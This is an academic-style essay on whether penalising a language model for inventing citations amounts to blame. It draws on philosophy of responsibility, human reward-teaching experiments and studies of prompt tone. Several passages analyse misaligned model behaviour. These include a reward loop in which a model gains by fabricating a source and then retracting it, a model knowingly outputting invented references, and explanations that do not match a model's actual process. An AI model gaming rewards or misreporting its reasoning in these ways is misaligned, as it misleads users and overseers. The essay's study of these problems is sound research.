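Raters' attitudes can also affect training through the labels they supply. A rater who has just caught a model inventing a paper may be annoyed and mark its next answer down too, making that label less accurate. This worry seems realistic because Hosking and colleagues found that an answer that was bad in one respect tended to look worse in others. A developer would therefore have reason to keep such attitudes out of the feedback even if they were entirely deserved.

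Training still involves value judgements. Someone has to decide whether to penalize an invented reference when the claim it supports is true, and how large the penalty should be. If a right answer earns 1 point, a penalty of 3 points means that one wrong answer cancels out three right ones. These are judgements about outputs and their effects on people. Making them doesn't require blaming the system, just as a building inspector can care a great deal about safety without resenting a cracked beam.

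### Participant and objective attitudes

The philosopher P. F. Strawson described something close to the inspector's stance in the essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), which still shapes most discussion of blame. He distinguished the *participant attitude* from the *objective attitude*. In the participant attitude, we respond to the good or ill will people show us, with gratitude, resentment, forgiveness or hurt feelings. We take the objective attitude when we see someone as a case to manage, treat or train. We take it toward very young children and people with severe delusions, and sometimes toward ordinary adults when we want a break from being involved with them.

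Strawson also described two ways in which resentment can be misplaced. In the first, the act showed no ill will, as when you tread on my hand because somebody pushed you, though you are still a person I could resent. In the second, the agent isn't someone we can hold to ordinary demands at all. Both could apply to the citation. If a model copied "Harlow and Pike" from a faulty bibliography in its prompt, something like the first case applies. If a model can't bear anyone good or ill will, the second applies to everything it outputs.

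Training a model is an obvious example of the objective attitude, and it works without the participant attitude. But this doesn't show that taking the participant attitude toward a model is always a mistake. Strawson thought that people couldn't give up that attitude toward one another even if a theory gave them reason to. Someone who has submitted an essay with an invented reference may well feel let down by the chatbot that supplied it, and that reaction may be confused or may have some use.

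### Is there any point in blaming a model?

In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) mostly set aside whether AI systems deserve blame and ask whether blaming them would do any good. They consider systems that represent the world, have states that work as goals, and can act on both, and they assume that many existing systems qualify. They discuss six functions that blame might serve. The last column below applies each function to the invented citation.

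| Function | What it requires | Invented citation |
|---|---|---|
| Retribution | A target that blame can harm | Not served, since blame causes the model no apparent pain or loss |
| Changing behaviour | A system that recognises blame and learns from it | Served only if the developer turns complaints into training data |
| Conversation about norms | People to talk to, who needn't include the target | Served when students and teachers discuss what went wrong |
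| Protest | Someone to stand up for, and usually an audience | Served when a student objects to having been misled |
| Signalling | An audience | Served when a librarian shows colleagues that she won't accept invented sources |
| Managing a relationship | Expectations that the system can breach | Served when the student stops relying on the model for references |

The middle of the table may look odd, because the model takes no part in the conversation and doesn't register the protest. Altehenger and Menges reply that much blame among people also fails to reach its target. We condemn slaveholders who died long ago and protest against dictators who will never hear of it. For the last function, they draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who thinks that to blame people is to revise one's relationship with them. They imagine an AI system that replaces a butler and is supposed to put the staff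 plan first. When it starts neglecting the plan to search for bargains online, the household stops relying on it and orders a replacement.

They conclude that there is a *pro tanto* reason to blame AI systems, one that other considerations may outweigh. Blaming someone who doesn't deserve it is normally unfair because blame hurts. This objection is much weaker if blame can't hurt a model. Retribution fails under the same assumption, so evidence that blame could hurt some future system would change both conclusions.

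The functions of blame that survive most clearly all take place among people, and none of them gives a developer a reason to put blame into a reward. The function relevant to training is changing behaviour, and a reward of −1 can do that whether or not anyone blames the model.

Altehenger and Menges also seem too optimistic about this function. They suggest that blame could work better on AI systems than on people, because a system that has learned its lesson will act on it and can't have weakness of will. Language models don't fit this description well. Some reasoning models represent internally that a problem has no solution but answer it anyway, and models' decisions to abstain often don't follow their stated confidence.

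The social functions of blame probably don't require blaming the *model*, either. The librarian can show her commitment to real sources by criticising the reference, or the company that sold the product. There could still be a pro tanto reason to blame the model, since that only requires that blaming it be one useful way to serve these functions.

### Could a model deserve blame?

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) make a more ambitious argument in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*. They describe a taxi driver who cares only about profit. He finds a man lying in a dark, narrow lane and runs him over because stopping would take time and nobody is watching. A self-driving taxi whose only goal is profit does the same for the same reason. They argue that if the driver's conduct shows that he is ruthless, the car's conduct shows that the car is ruthless too.

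They mean blameworthiness in a limited sense that philosophers call *attributability*. An agent is blameworthy in this sense if its conduct expresses something bad about it, which makes it fitting to judge the agent negatively and disapprove of what it did. This kind of blame doesn't have to involve anger, and it doesn't imply that the agent deserves punishment.

Blameworthy conduct has to express a poor "quality of will", an idea that goes back to Strawson. Altehenger and colleagues use a version by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder that refers to desires instead of will. An agent is blameworthy for an action if it acted because it has an intrinsic desire for something bad or lacks one for something good. An intrinsic desire is one that doesn't depend on a further desire, and the good ones include desires to relieve suffering and to tell the truth. A model might therefore be blameworthy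 for inventing a citation if it did so because it had no desire to tell the truth.

#### Do rewards give a model desires?

This requires a model to be able to have desires. On one standard theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Arpaly and Schroeder prefer a theory much closer to reinforcement learning. On their view, an agent desires something if it has a learning system in which representing that thing makes a positive learning signal more likely. A dancer whose steps improve because his partner's smiles reinforce them desires smiles. Altehenger and colleagues say that, by the same reasoning, a game-playing program that learns from a player's positive feedback desires positive feedback.

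This fits badly with Turner's view that reward may strengthen the pursuit of something other than reward. On his view, what triggers the signal is a poor guide to what the trained system pursues. Also, a language model's parameters are normally fixed by the time a student asks it about naps, so nothing it writes produces a learning signal. There was a signal during training, but a separate grader usually computed it. The reward theory therefore seems to attribute the desire to the whole training set-up, or to imply that the model has no such desire when it writes the citation. The dispositional theory avoids both problems and is probably a better basis for the argument.

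#### When a missing desire explains an invented citation

The missing desire must also explain the action. Altehenger and colleagues borrow an example about failed crops to show when an absence can explain something. Lack of rain can explain why the crops failed, because rain was a realistic possibility. It makes no sense to say that they failed because aliens didn't give eternal life to every creature on Earth, although that would have saved them too.

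For the citation, there must be a realistic alternative in which the model desired to tell the truth, and in that alternative it must not have invented the paper. The first condition is easy to meet if models can have desires at all, because the developer could have trained the model differently. Whether the second is met depends on how the model came to produce the citation.

Suppose the model's internal activations distinguish invented references from real ones, but its training rewarded answers that looked complete, so it gives an invented reference anyway. A version disposed to tell the truth would have left it out. Both conditions hold, so the model is blameworthy in the limited sense.

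Now suppose the model assigns the nonexistent "Harlow and Pike, 2017" a high probability for the same reasons it assigns one to real papers. A version of the model that wanted to tell the truth would have made the same mistake, so the lack of that desire doesn't explain the mistake, and the model isn't blameworthy. A grader that checks only whether the paper exists gives −1 in both cases, so it can't be tracking blameworthiness, even if this kind of blameworthiness exists.

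#### Objections from the model's origins

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that robots can't be responsible because engineers gave them their goals, which makes them like people who have been manipulated into wrongdoing. Altehenger and colleagues answer that a ruthless person is ruthless however he became so. His history might make it unfair to punish him, but it doesn't make the description false. Their answer seems right about descriptions of character.

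Altehenger and colleagues' treatment of animals and children is more problematic. They argue that a dog or a toddler isn't to blame for lacking a desire not to kill people, because neither could realistically have acquired one. A self-driving taxi could have, because its programmers could easily have given it one. On this account, a machine is open to blame partly because someone else could have built it differently, which seems more like a reason to blame the builder. They do allow that the designers may be blameworthy too.

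#### Answering for an output

According to Altehenger and colleagues, the philosopher Daniel Tigard has argued that AI systems can be blameworthy in the sense of *answerability*, a kind of responsibility that concerns an agent's reasons for what it did. He has also proposed designing systems that can tell users why they produced an output, and suggested that reinforcement learning could let a system adjust its behaviour when people blame it. But Altehenger and colleagues also cite him in connection with the objection that a machine can be "indifferent" to morality only metaphorically. A machine might therefore be able to answer for an output and change in response to criticism without having been callous or careless as a person can be.

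Current language models meet the first of these conditions only superficially. A model asked why it cited "Harlow and Pike" will give an explanation, but that explanation may have little to do with what produced the reference. It is easier to make a model adjust to criticism, although in most products this happens only if the developer uses the complaint in later training.

### Is there a separate kind of blame for bad thinking?

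The claim about naps was true, and perhaps the invented source harmed nobody. If anything here deserves blame, it may be a failure of inquiry rather than a moral wrong. Philosophers call blame for such failures epistemic blame. A typical target is a friend who forms his political views entirely from his Facebook feed.

According to the survey article *Epistemic Blame*, a person who epistemically blames someone must be engaged by the failing in some way, not merely judge it negatively. This engagement doesn't have to be anger, since people can calmly blame a burglar they read about in the paper. So a developer who feels nothing when penalising a model may still be blaming it.

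On Jessica Brown's account, to blame someone is to believe that they have culpably broken a norm of good thinking and to want them not to have done so. This belief and desire together dispose the blamer to reproach them, feel upset or ask for their reasons. Cameron Boult's account, which adapts Scanlon's, starts from the expectations that members of a community have of one another as sources of information. To blame someone is to judge that they have fallen short of those expectations and to change the relationship accordingly, usually by trusting them less. Piovarchy (2025) says in *Scepticism About Epistemic Blame Scepticism* that blame puts pressure on people to follow norms until they have internalised them.

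A reward of −1 contains no beliefs, desires or expectations, so it isn't blame on any of these accounts. The table shows whether the developer who sets the reward or a user who finds the fake reference could be blaming the model.

| Account | Conditions that are easy to meet | Conditions that are doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Brown's | The developer wants the model not to have invented the paper | The developer believes the model was culpable |
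| Boult's | The user trusts the model's references less | The user and the model have a relationship with expectations and intentions on both sides |
| Piovarchy's | Outside pressure gradually changes how the model behaves | The pressure works because the model finds blame unpleasant |

The training can work even if nobody meets the conditions in the last column. The developer can want better citations, change the model's behaviour and rely on the model less without believing it was culpable.

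#### Does blame add anything to evaluation?

Some philosophers doubt that epistemic blame exists even among people. Tim Smartt argues that ordinary evaluation already does what epistemic blame is supposed to do, since calling someone's belief irrational warns others not to rely on that person and puts pressure on the person to do better. Benjamin Matheson and Per-Erik Milam argue that blame for non-moral failings is never justified, and that apparent examples are either really moral blame or inappropriate.

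Piovarchy thinks the argument from cases ends in a standoff because each side reports different intuitions about the cases. His answer to Smartt is more useful. He suggests that evaluation might exert some pressure but not enough, just as calmly telling a wrongdoer that he did wrong is a poor way to get an apology. We can also say that someone is too irrational to rely on but that we don't blame him for it, which would make little sense if blaming someone were the same as judging him unreliable.

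The second point supports separating the reliability estimate from the attitude. The first applies much better to people than to models. People can dismiss an evaluation, so blame may be needed to make them take it seriously. A penalty changes a model's parameters whether or not it expresses blame. Smartt's claim that blame is redundant may therefore be right about reinforcement learning but wrong about people.

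#### Lowering trust without blame

Boult's account is the most relevant in practice, because a sensible user trusts a system less after finding a fake reference. Heil (2025), in *Trust Reductions, Epistemic Blame, and Preventative Measures*, argues that reducing trust isn't blame. If an elderly mother with dementia sends money to an email scammer, her children will trust her financial judgement less, but they won't blame her.

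He compares lowering trust to measures in German criminal law that are meant to prevent harm, not to punish. A court can take away the driving licence of someone whose medical condition makes them dangerous on the road, even if they did nothing culpable. It can also take away the licence of an illegal street racer, who may be punished as well. So people often losing trust in someone they blame is no evidence that losing trust is a way of blaming.

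Boult replies that lowering trust counts as blame only if the failing reveals something bad about how the person regards others who depend on them. Heil answers that people can seem blameworthy for ordinary slips that reveal nothing about their regard for anyone, such as clumsily picking up the wrong newspaper and so believing the wrong lottery numbers. He also repeats an objection that Boult's account can count curiosity as blame, if curiosity is a fitting response to the failing. It would be odd to say that a developer who wonders why a model invents papers and inspects its activations is blaming it.

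Heil writes about people, but most of his conditions carry over to a model that invents citations:

| Condition for lowering trust | The invented citation |
|---|---|
| It responds to a failure in thinking or informing | Met, at least in that the output misinforms |
| It has unwelcome consequences for the target | Met only in a thin sense, since users rely on the model less |
| It doesn't require culpability | Met |
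| More failures are likely enough to justify it | Depends on the model's record |
| It lasts only as long as the cause does | Met if users reconsider after an update |

The fourth condition needs evidence. Heil thinks that a single lapse usually isn't enough to reduce trust in an ordinary person, who may just have been tired. For a model, one invented citation can say more. Suppose that half of all models invent 1% of their references and the other half invent 30%. If the first reference a user checks turns out to be invented, the chance that the model is one of the bad ones rises from 50% to

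$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.30}{0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.01} \approx 97\%$$

and the chance that its next reference is invented rises from about 16% to 29%. The user should trust the model's references less, but this is no reason to distrust its arithmetic. If the developer connects the model to a library catalogue, the old record may no longer apply, and the user should check again. Heil adds that some preventive measures also aim at rehabilitation, for which retraining is the obvious equivalent. A developer can therefore do everything useful in response to the fake citation without blaming the model, and it makes no practical difference whether some philosophers would call part of this "blame".

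### Does blaming the system protect its makers?

The main argument that blaming a model does harm is that it draws attention away from the people who built and sold the model. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, describe a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth. Families of patients who had died alleged that an algorithm called nH Predict had denied care that doctors had approved. They also alleged that the company knew 90% of the denials were wrong and relied on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing, and says that the tool was only a guide and that people made every decision. In a case like this, an insurer would benefit if the algorithm were blamed instead.

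Altehenger and Menges accept that this worry is serious. They reply that their reason for blaming AI systems can be outweighed, and that sometimes it will be right to blame only the company. They also point to cases where no person is blameworthy, and to cases where a victim needs support at once but the blameworthy person can't be reached.

The second of these replies is weak for invented citations. It depends on what philosophers call a *responsibility gap*, which arises when a system does something that nobody could have foreseen or controlled. Developers know that their models invent references, and they measure hallucination rates before release. They also choose the reward and the user warnings. We can examine those decisions without holding developers culpable for every false output, since a developer may have taken reasonable care and disclosed the remaining risk.

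#### Complaints as evidence

Killoran and Park argue that AI systems can't be responsible because responsibility requires intentions, moral understanding and the ability to make amends, and AI systems have none of these. Still, they don't want institutions to dismiss people who blame AI systems. These people's complaints contain information about what went wrong and who should fix it. Killoran and Park sort the complaints into three types. The examples below are hypothetical.

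| Type of complaint | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "I have no idea why it made up a paper." | The developer hasn't explained how the system works or how it fails |
| Diminished control | "The essay tool added references and wouldn't let me remove them." | Whoever designed or deployed it gave the user too little authority |
| Condemnation | "It should never invent a source." | The system has crossed a line that people regard as fundamental |

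This is a sensible way to read complaints, and it makes blame useful even if the model doesn't deserve it. However, the proposal is an opinion piece that builds on earlier research, and it doesn't test whether sorting complaints this way leads investigators to the right cause. A user can be baffled by a fault that no explanation would have prevented. Complaints also come only from people who noticed the error. A student who never looks up "Harlow and Pike" won't blame anybody, so a developer who relied on blame would miss the most convincing fabrications.

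#### Who stands behind the claim?

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, give a different reason to focus on people rather than the model. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something commits the speaker to defending it. Speakers must also act as if they meant what they said. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but doesn't think of grabbing a favourite toy and leaving, hasn't asserted that it is. If assertion requires responsibility and machines can't be responsible, then machines can't assert anything. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's output can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for the output.

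On this view, "Harlow and Pike, 2017" wasn't a lie, or even a false assertion, because nobody asserted it. The penalty therefore can't be a rebuke for breaking one's word. Even if training worked perfectly and the model gave only real references, it still wouldn't be vouching for them, so somebody else would have to.

The conclusion seems too strong if it covers every way an output could support a belief. A thermometer that has proved accurate gives people reason to believe its readings even if nobody vouches for it, and a user who has checked a model's references on a subject has the same kind of evidence. The user lacks *testimony*, in which a speaker takes some responsibility for being right and can be held accountable for being wrong.

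*The Polite Liar* proposed judging a model's outputs as if they were assertions, and a grader can do this whether or not they are. But the resulting score goes to the optimiser and doesn't help a student who has cited a paper that doesn't exist. If anyone owes the student an explanation, a correction or compensation, it is the developer who released the model, or the school or company that told the student to rely on it. The difference between scoring an output and making amends to the person it misled matters most to people who can't check the output themselves.

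## Does it matter in practice whether a correction reads as a judgement?

Attitudes could matter in practice even though a reward of −1 has no tone. People choose what to praise or punish partly by how they see the learner, and the wording of a written correction becomes part of what the model processes. The evidence on how people give feedback is fairly strong, but it comes from experiments with virtual dogs, robots and Tetris, so it applies to false outputs only by analogy. The experiments on wording measure models' errors directly, but their results are mixed.

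### Do people use rewards as payments or as messages?

Parents who give a toddler a sticker for using the toilet might expect the child to want more stickers, or to understand that this was the right thing to do. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested which kind of learner people assume they are teaching. They asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without crossing the garden. After each step, the trainer could give treats, praise the dog, do nothing, scold it or give it a mild shock.

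A learner that takes feedback as a comment on each step will learn the route from praise for right steps and scolding for wrong ones. A reward-maximising learner, the kind that standard reinforcement learning produces, may not. Suppose praise is worth +0.5 and a scolding −0.5, and the dog walks in a loop:

| Step | Feedback |
|---|---|
| Up the path | +0.5 |
| Up the path again | +0.5 |
| Right along the path, to the tile beside the house | +0.5 |
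| Down into the garden | −0.5 |
| Down through the garden | −0.5 |
| Left out of the garden, back to the start | +0.5 |
| Total | +1.0 |

If treats at the door are worth 1 point, going straight to the house earns 2.5 points in four steps. A dog with ten steps can earn 3.5 points by walking the loop before going in, and a dog with no limit on steps would have no reason to go in.

In the experiment, 36 of the 39 trainers gave feedback that contained at least one profitable loop. They didn't seem to think dogs would find the loop unpleasant. 35 of the 39 said a dog would rather get two scoldings and four praises, as in the loop above, than no feedback. An earlier report on the same experiment, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* by Ho, Littman and colleagues, found only one trainer whose feedback suited a reward-maximising learner.

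Ho and colleagues then repeated the experiment with different labels on the scale. One group could use only shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, while another could use only scolding and praise. In the physical group, 36 of 40 people gave feedback that contained profitable loops, as did 35 of 40 in the verbal group. People apparently use biscuits to express a judgement, just as they use praise.

In later experiments, people trained real learning algorithms and were much more successful at teaching the whole task to those that treated feedback as comments than to those that treated it as reward. The reward-maximising algorithms learned to stay on the path but often didn't go into the house, and the trainers did not respond by cutting their praise. Describing the learner as a four-year-old boy produced much the same result. But in an experiment where a dog walked the route perfectly for seven days,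 people gradually reduced their praise until the loop no longer earned reliably more than zero.

People also seem to take punishment as a message. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to work as well as a harmful one. Ho and colleagues also cite research in which people who punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if the offender showed they had understood the message. This may be why a user wants an apology from a chatbot that invented a citation, even though the apology doesn't change the chatbot's parameters.

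### Praise for putting a mistake right

A loop much like the dog's can occur in conversations about facts. Suppose a developer scores each reply, and a model has no source for a claim about naps. Saying so at once earns 0. Inventing a paper loses 0.5, but withdrawing it when the user objects earns +1, because the rater is pleased to see the model admit its mistake. The model therefore earns more in total (0.5) by inventing a paper and retracting it than by admitting at the start that it has no source.

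This can happen even if the model doesn't want praise, because training makes higher-scoring conversations more likely. If training uses the total score for the conversation, it favours inventing papers and then retracting them. The rater's feedback makes sense as a set of comments, since inventing the paper was bad and withdrawing it was good, and it fails only because the training procedure adds up the scores.

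The developer can remove the net gain by making the penalty for the invention at least as large as the bonus for withdrawing it. Ho and colleagues suggest similar fixes for the dog, such as rewarding it only when it enters the house, or punishing backward steps enough to cancel the praise. In their simulations, a teacher who rewarded only arrival and punished detours could train every algorithm, including those that treated feedback as comments. So a developer doesn't necessarily have to choose between the two readings. Rewards for confessions also avoid the loop if an accurate report on a clean answer earns as much as an accurate report on a faulty one.

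### Feedback relative to what the learner usually does

Another solution is to change how the learner interprets the feedback. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that people judge a step against the learner's past behaviour as well as the goal. They told participants that a virtual dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at a task and showed them examples. The dog behaved that way for two rounds. In the third, it took the same safe but indirect route whatever its described skill, and participants rated its first step from −50 to 50.

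| The dog's earlier behaviour | Average feedback on the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and punish it when it wasn't. The difference between the last two rows wasn't statistically significant.

This makes feedback look inconsistent if it is supposed to measure how good an action is. It makes more sense as an advantage, which MacGlashan and colleagues define as

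$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the expected total reward after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the expected total from the learner's usual behaviour there. Suppose a model gets a reward of 0 for inventing a paper, 0.5 for writing "some studies suggest" without naming any, and 1 for admitting that it has no source. If it invents a paper 90% of the time and is vague otherwise, *V*(*s*) is 0.05, so the vague answer has an advantage of +0.45. If it later admits that it has no source 90% of the time and is vague otherwise, *V*(*s*) is 0.95, and the same vague answer has an advantage of −0.45. A teacher can therefore praise the vague answer early in training and criticise it later without changing standards.

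Their algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), treats a person's feedback *f* as an estimate of this advantage. Leaving out its adjustments for delayed feedback, it changes the parameters θ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha f\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

where π(*a*|*s*) is the probability the policy gave to the action and α sets the size of the change. Praise makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. The algorithm doesn't search for ways to collect more praise later, so the dog's loop holds no attraction. GRPO's update has much the same form, but COACH takes the advantage from the teacher's impression of how the learner usually behaves.

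MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to train a wheeled robot in five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. With an older method, TAMER, the robot learned only three of them. TAMER predicts how much feedback a person would give for each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. In one demonstration, the trainer first gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying still near a ball, then only one when it stayed again. The weaker praise lowered TAMER's prediction, and the robot drove off. Under COACH, any praise for staying would have made staying more likely.

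A reward model trained on absolute ratings of a language model's answers could make the same mistake. If raters are delighted the first time a model admits it has no source but only satisfied the hundredth time, the reward model may learn to treat the later admissions as worse. Asking raters to compare two answers reduces this problem, because they judge both with the same expectations.

COACH has weaknesses too. The robot's trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the algorithm worked. COACH's guarantee also assumes that people's feedback tracks the advantage, but many of Ho and colleagues' trainers praised a dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house, and COACH would reinforce those steps. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH could behave sub-optimally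 even when the feedback was an advantage. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for advantages and two other kinds of feedback.

#### Which beliefs about the learner matter?

The dog experiment shows that people's beliefs about a learner's *ability* can change the feedback they give it. Whether they believe it is learning at all may matter less. In *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012), students gave positive or negative feedback to a program playing Tetris. Some knew that the program was learning from them, while others thought they were criticising a recording. The researchers expected this to affect how often people gave feedback and how well the program learned, but they found no detectable difference in either across the 57 students they analysed. A Bayesian comparison favoured "no difference" by more than four to one on both measures.

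In a second experiment, some programs were designed to play worse when their trainer's attention flagged. The researchers hoped this misbehaviour would attract more feedback and so improve learning. It didn't significantly increase feedback overall, and these programs ended up playing worse than the ones that always chose the move they rated highest. Among the more successful trainers, misbehaviour seemed to attract slightly more feedback, but the evidence was marginal. The researchers suggest that frustrated trainers may have given worse feedback, or that bad moves may have provided less useful examples.

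A model's reputation therefore seems more likely to bias someone labelling its false outputs than the knowledge that the labels will train it. A rater who has seen a model invent ten papers may welcome a vague answer from it that would disappoint them from a more reliable model. If the developer wants to know whether an answer is true or supported, the rater should judge it without knowing which model wrote it or how that model performed before.

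### Does rudeness make models more accurate?

Tone can also affect a model directly when it is part of the prompt. Most experiments on this add a polite, rude or emotional sentence to a question and measure how often the model answers correctly. They change the prompt but not the model's parameters, so they don't show how training on rude corrections would affect a model.

In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) tested GPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions, each written in five versions with openings that ranged from "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" to "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Accuracy rose steadily with rudeness, from 80.8% for the politest prompts to 84.8% for the rudest.

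Four percentage points on 50 questions is a difference of two questions. Dobariya and Kumar reported it as statistically significant, but they compared ten runs on the same 50 questions. Their test shows that the difference was stable on those questions, not that it would appear on others.

Dobariya and Kumar repeated the test in February 2026, and the pattern was gone. GPT-4o got 82.2% right with the politest prompts, 82.6% with the rudest and 80.4% with no added sentence. Their follow-up paper, *Mind Your Tone* (2026), also tested four models on 570 questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. It added flattery and threats, such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you". The table gives the percentage of right answers, averaged over ten runs.

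| Model | Nothing added | Very polite | Very rude | Threat | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 79.3 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 80.3 | 78.0 | 71.2 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.7 | 89.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 72.6 | 67.0 | 64.2 | 60.5 |

Threats lowered accuracy in three of the four models, by 11 points for GPT-5-nano, and raised it slightly in the other. Flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's accuracy more than threats did. So rudeness doesn't generally improve accuracy, and hostility isn't the only tone that can lower it.

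Some of these effects may not come from tone. The threats and flattery added several irrelevant sentences to the prompt, while the neutral prompts added none. A fair test would also include an equally long opening on an irrelevant topic, such as the weather. The size of the effect also depended heavily on the questions. GPT-5-nano's 11-point drop on MMLU suggests that the original 50 questions were too easy to reveal the effect. The model got at least 99.2% of those 50 right in every tone, which Dobariya and Kumar took as a sign that more advanced models are impervious to tone.

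Other studies also give little reason to insult a model. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) tested GPT, Gemini and Llama models and found higher accuracy with neutral or very polite prompts than with very rude ones in 27 of 36 comparisons. Very rude prompts did better in five, and many of the differences weren't statistically significant. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that adding a fixed emotional sentence usually changed average accuracy only slightly, in a direction that varied with the task, the model and the emotion. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) found that emotional prompts changed accuracy by only about 2% or less on questions designed to measure sycophancy, where a frustrated or insecure user might be expected to get more agreement.

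A wrong answer on these tests is a false output, but the results provide much less evidence about unjustified ones. Dobariya and Kumar's prompts, for instance, told the model to reply with a single letter, so it couldn't say "I don't know". A rude prompt that made a model guess more often would look the same on this test as one that made it reason worse.

### Tone and pressure to answer

Experiments with vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are closer to the problem of unjustified answers. *Tone Matters* (2026) tested such models with increasingly forceful prompts about things that weren't in the images. Stronger pressure generally made the models more likely to invent something, but the most coercive prompts sometimes made them invent less, express less confidence or refuse to answer.

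A related study, *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), used five prompts for each image, ranging from cautious or neutral requests to forceful demands for a definite answer. It describes tone as the only thing that varied, but a demand for a definite answer also changes the instruction by telling the model not to abstain. GPT-5-mini gave far more wrong answers on SimpleQA when a prompt containing no insults told it to make its best guess.

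A written correction can vary in both respects independently:

| | Allows the model to abstain | Demands a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | "This paper doesn't exist. If you can't find a real source, say so." | "This paper doesn't exist. Give the correct reference." |
| **Scornful** | "You made this up, you useless machine. If you can't find a real source, say so." | "You made this up, you useless machine. Give the correct reference." |

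The vision experiments move roughly from the top left of this table to the bottom right, changing tone and instructions together, so they can't show how much of the extra invention comes from scorn. Because instructions affect guessing so much, what a correction asks for (the column) probably matters more than its tone (the row). A polite correction that demands a reference the model doesn't have still encourages it to make something up again.

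### Wording that ends up in training

Some methods that train models on written critiques depend on how the model responds to the critique, and the critique's tone could affect that response. In SDPO, for example, a token's advantage depends on how much the feedback changes that token's probability.

Suppose the model writes in its original answer that naps "clearly" help memory, and it gave "clearly" a probability of 20%. If a neutral critique of the fake citation lowers that probability to 18%, the word's advantage is ln(0.18/0.2), or about −0.11. If a scornful critique makes the model more timid and lowers the probability to 5%, the advantage is about −1.39. Training would then push against "clearly" about 13 times as hard, even though the claim is true and both critiques make the same factual point.

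These numbers are invented, and the tone experiments can't provide real ones because they involved no training. But a critique's tone could plausibly have such an effect, since Kim and colleagues' model picked up the confident manner of its training solutions as well as their content. A developer who trains on users' complaints could reduce the risk by rewriting them as plain statements of the fault, which would also remove demands that encourage guessing.

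The instructions that accompany a reward may matter more than the tone of a critique. If a training prompt tells the model to answer only when it knows the answer, but the grader gives full credit for lucky guesses, the model can earn more reward by ignoring the instruction and may learn to ignore similar instructions elsewhere. If the prompt says that guesses are welcome, the same reward is consistent with the prompt, and the model may learn to guess only when it has permission. The model trained by He and colleagues did learn to respond to the confidence target in its prompt, but they changed the penalty along with the prompt, so their experiment doesn't show what changing the prompt alone would do.

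### Is there a case for neutral wording anyway?

Neutral wording seems the best default even if we have no concern for the model. Insults don't reliably improve accuracy, and threats sometimes reduce it a lot. Dobariya and Kumar advised against hostile prompts, although their own results seemed to favour such prompts, because insulting language could make systems worse for the people who use them and encourage harmful communication habits.

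The model's welfare is another reason to leave abuse out of corrections. If there is even a small chance that abuse could harm a model, leaving it out avoids that risk with almost no downside. This argument doesn't require believing that current models have feelings. Altehenger and Menges' case for blaming AI systems relied partly on the assumption that blame can't hurt them, so anyone unsure about that has a reason to be more careful.

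However, the tone experiments aren't evidence that harsh wording distresses models. GPT-5-nano got fewer questions right when threatened, but Gemini 2.5 Flash got slightly more right, and Flash Lite did worst when flattered. If a drop in accuracy were a sign of distress, flattery would have distressed Flash Lite more than a threat to destroy it. Dobariya and Kumar point out that a polite phrase is just a string of words to the model, and that nobody knows whether its emotional content matters.

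An apology or an expression of despair after repeated criticism would be weak evidence too. Models learn from text in which people apologise and despair when criticised, so a model would be likely to write such things whether or not it felt anything. Training can also make these replies more or less common without changing any feelings that might lie behind them. A model's words alone therefore can't settle whether it has feelings.

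The welfare argument gives a developer a reason to remove insults from written corrections, but not to shrink a penalty. If negative rewards themselves could harm a model, polite wording wouldn't help, because the reward would still be −1. If only the wording could harm it, the developer could describe the fault plainly and keep a strong penalty for invented citations.

A plain correction doesn't have to be encouraging. Flattery lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy by about 4 points and Flash Lite's by about 10. Praising an answer that cites an invented source could also mislead a rater or user who reads the correction. "This paper doesn't exist" identifies the fault without being hostile or kind.
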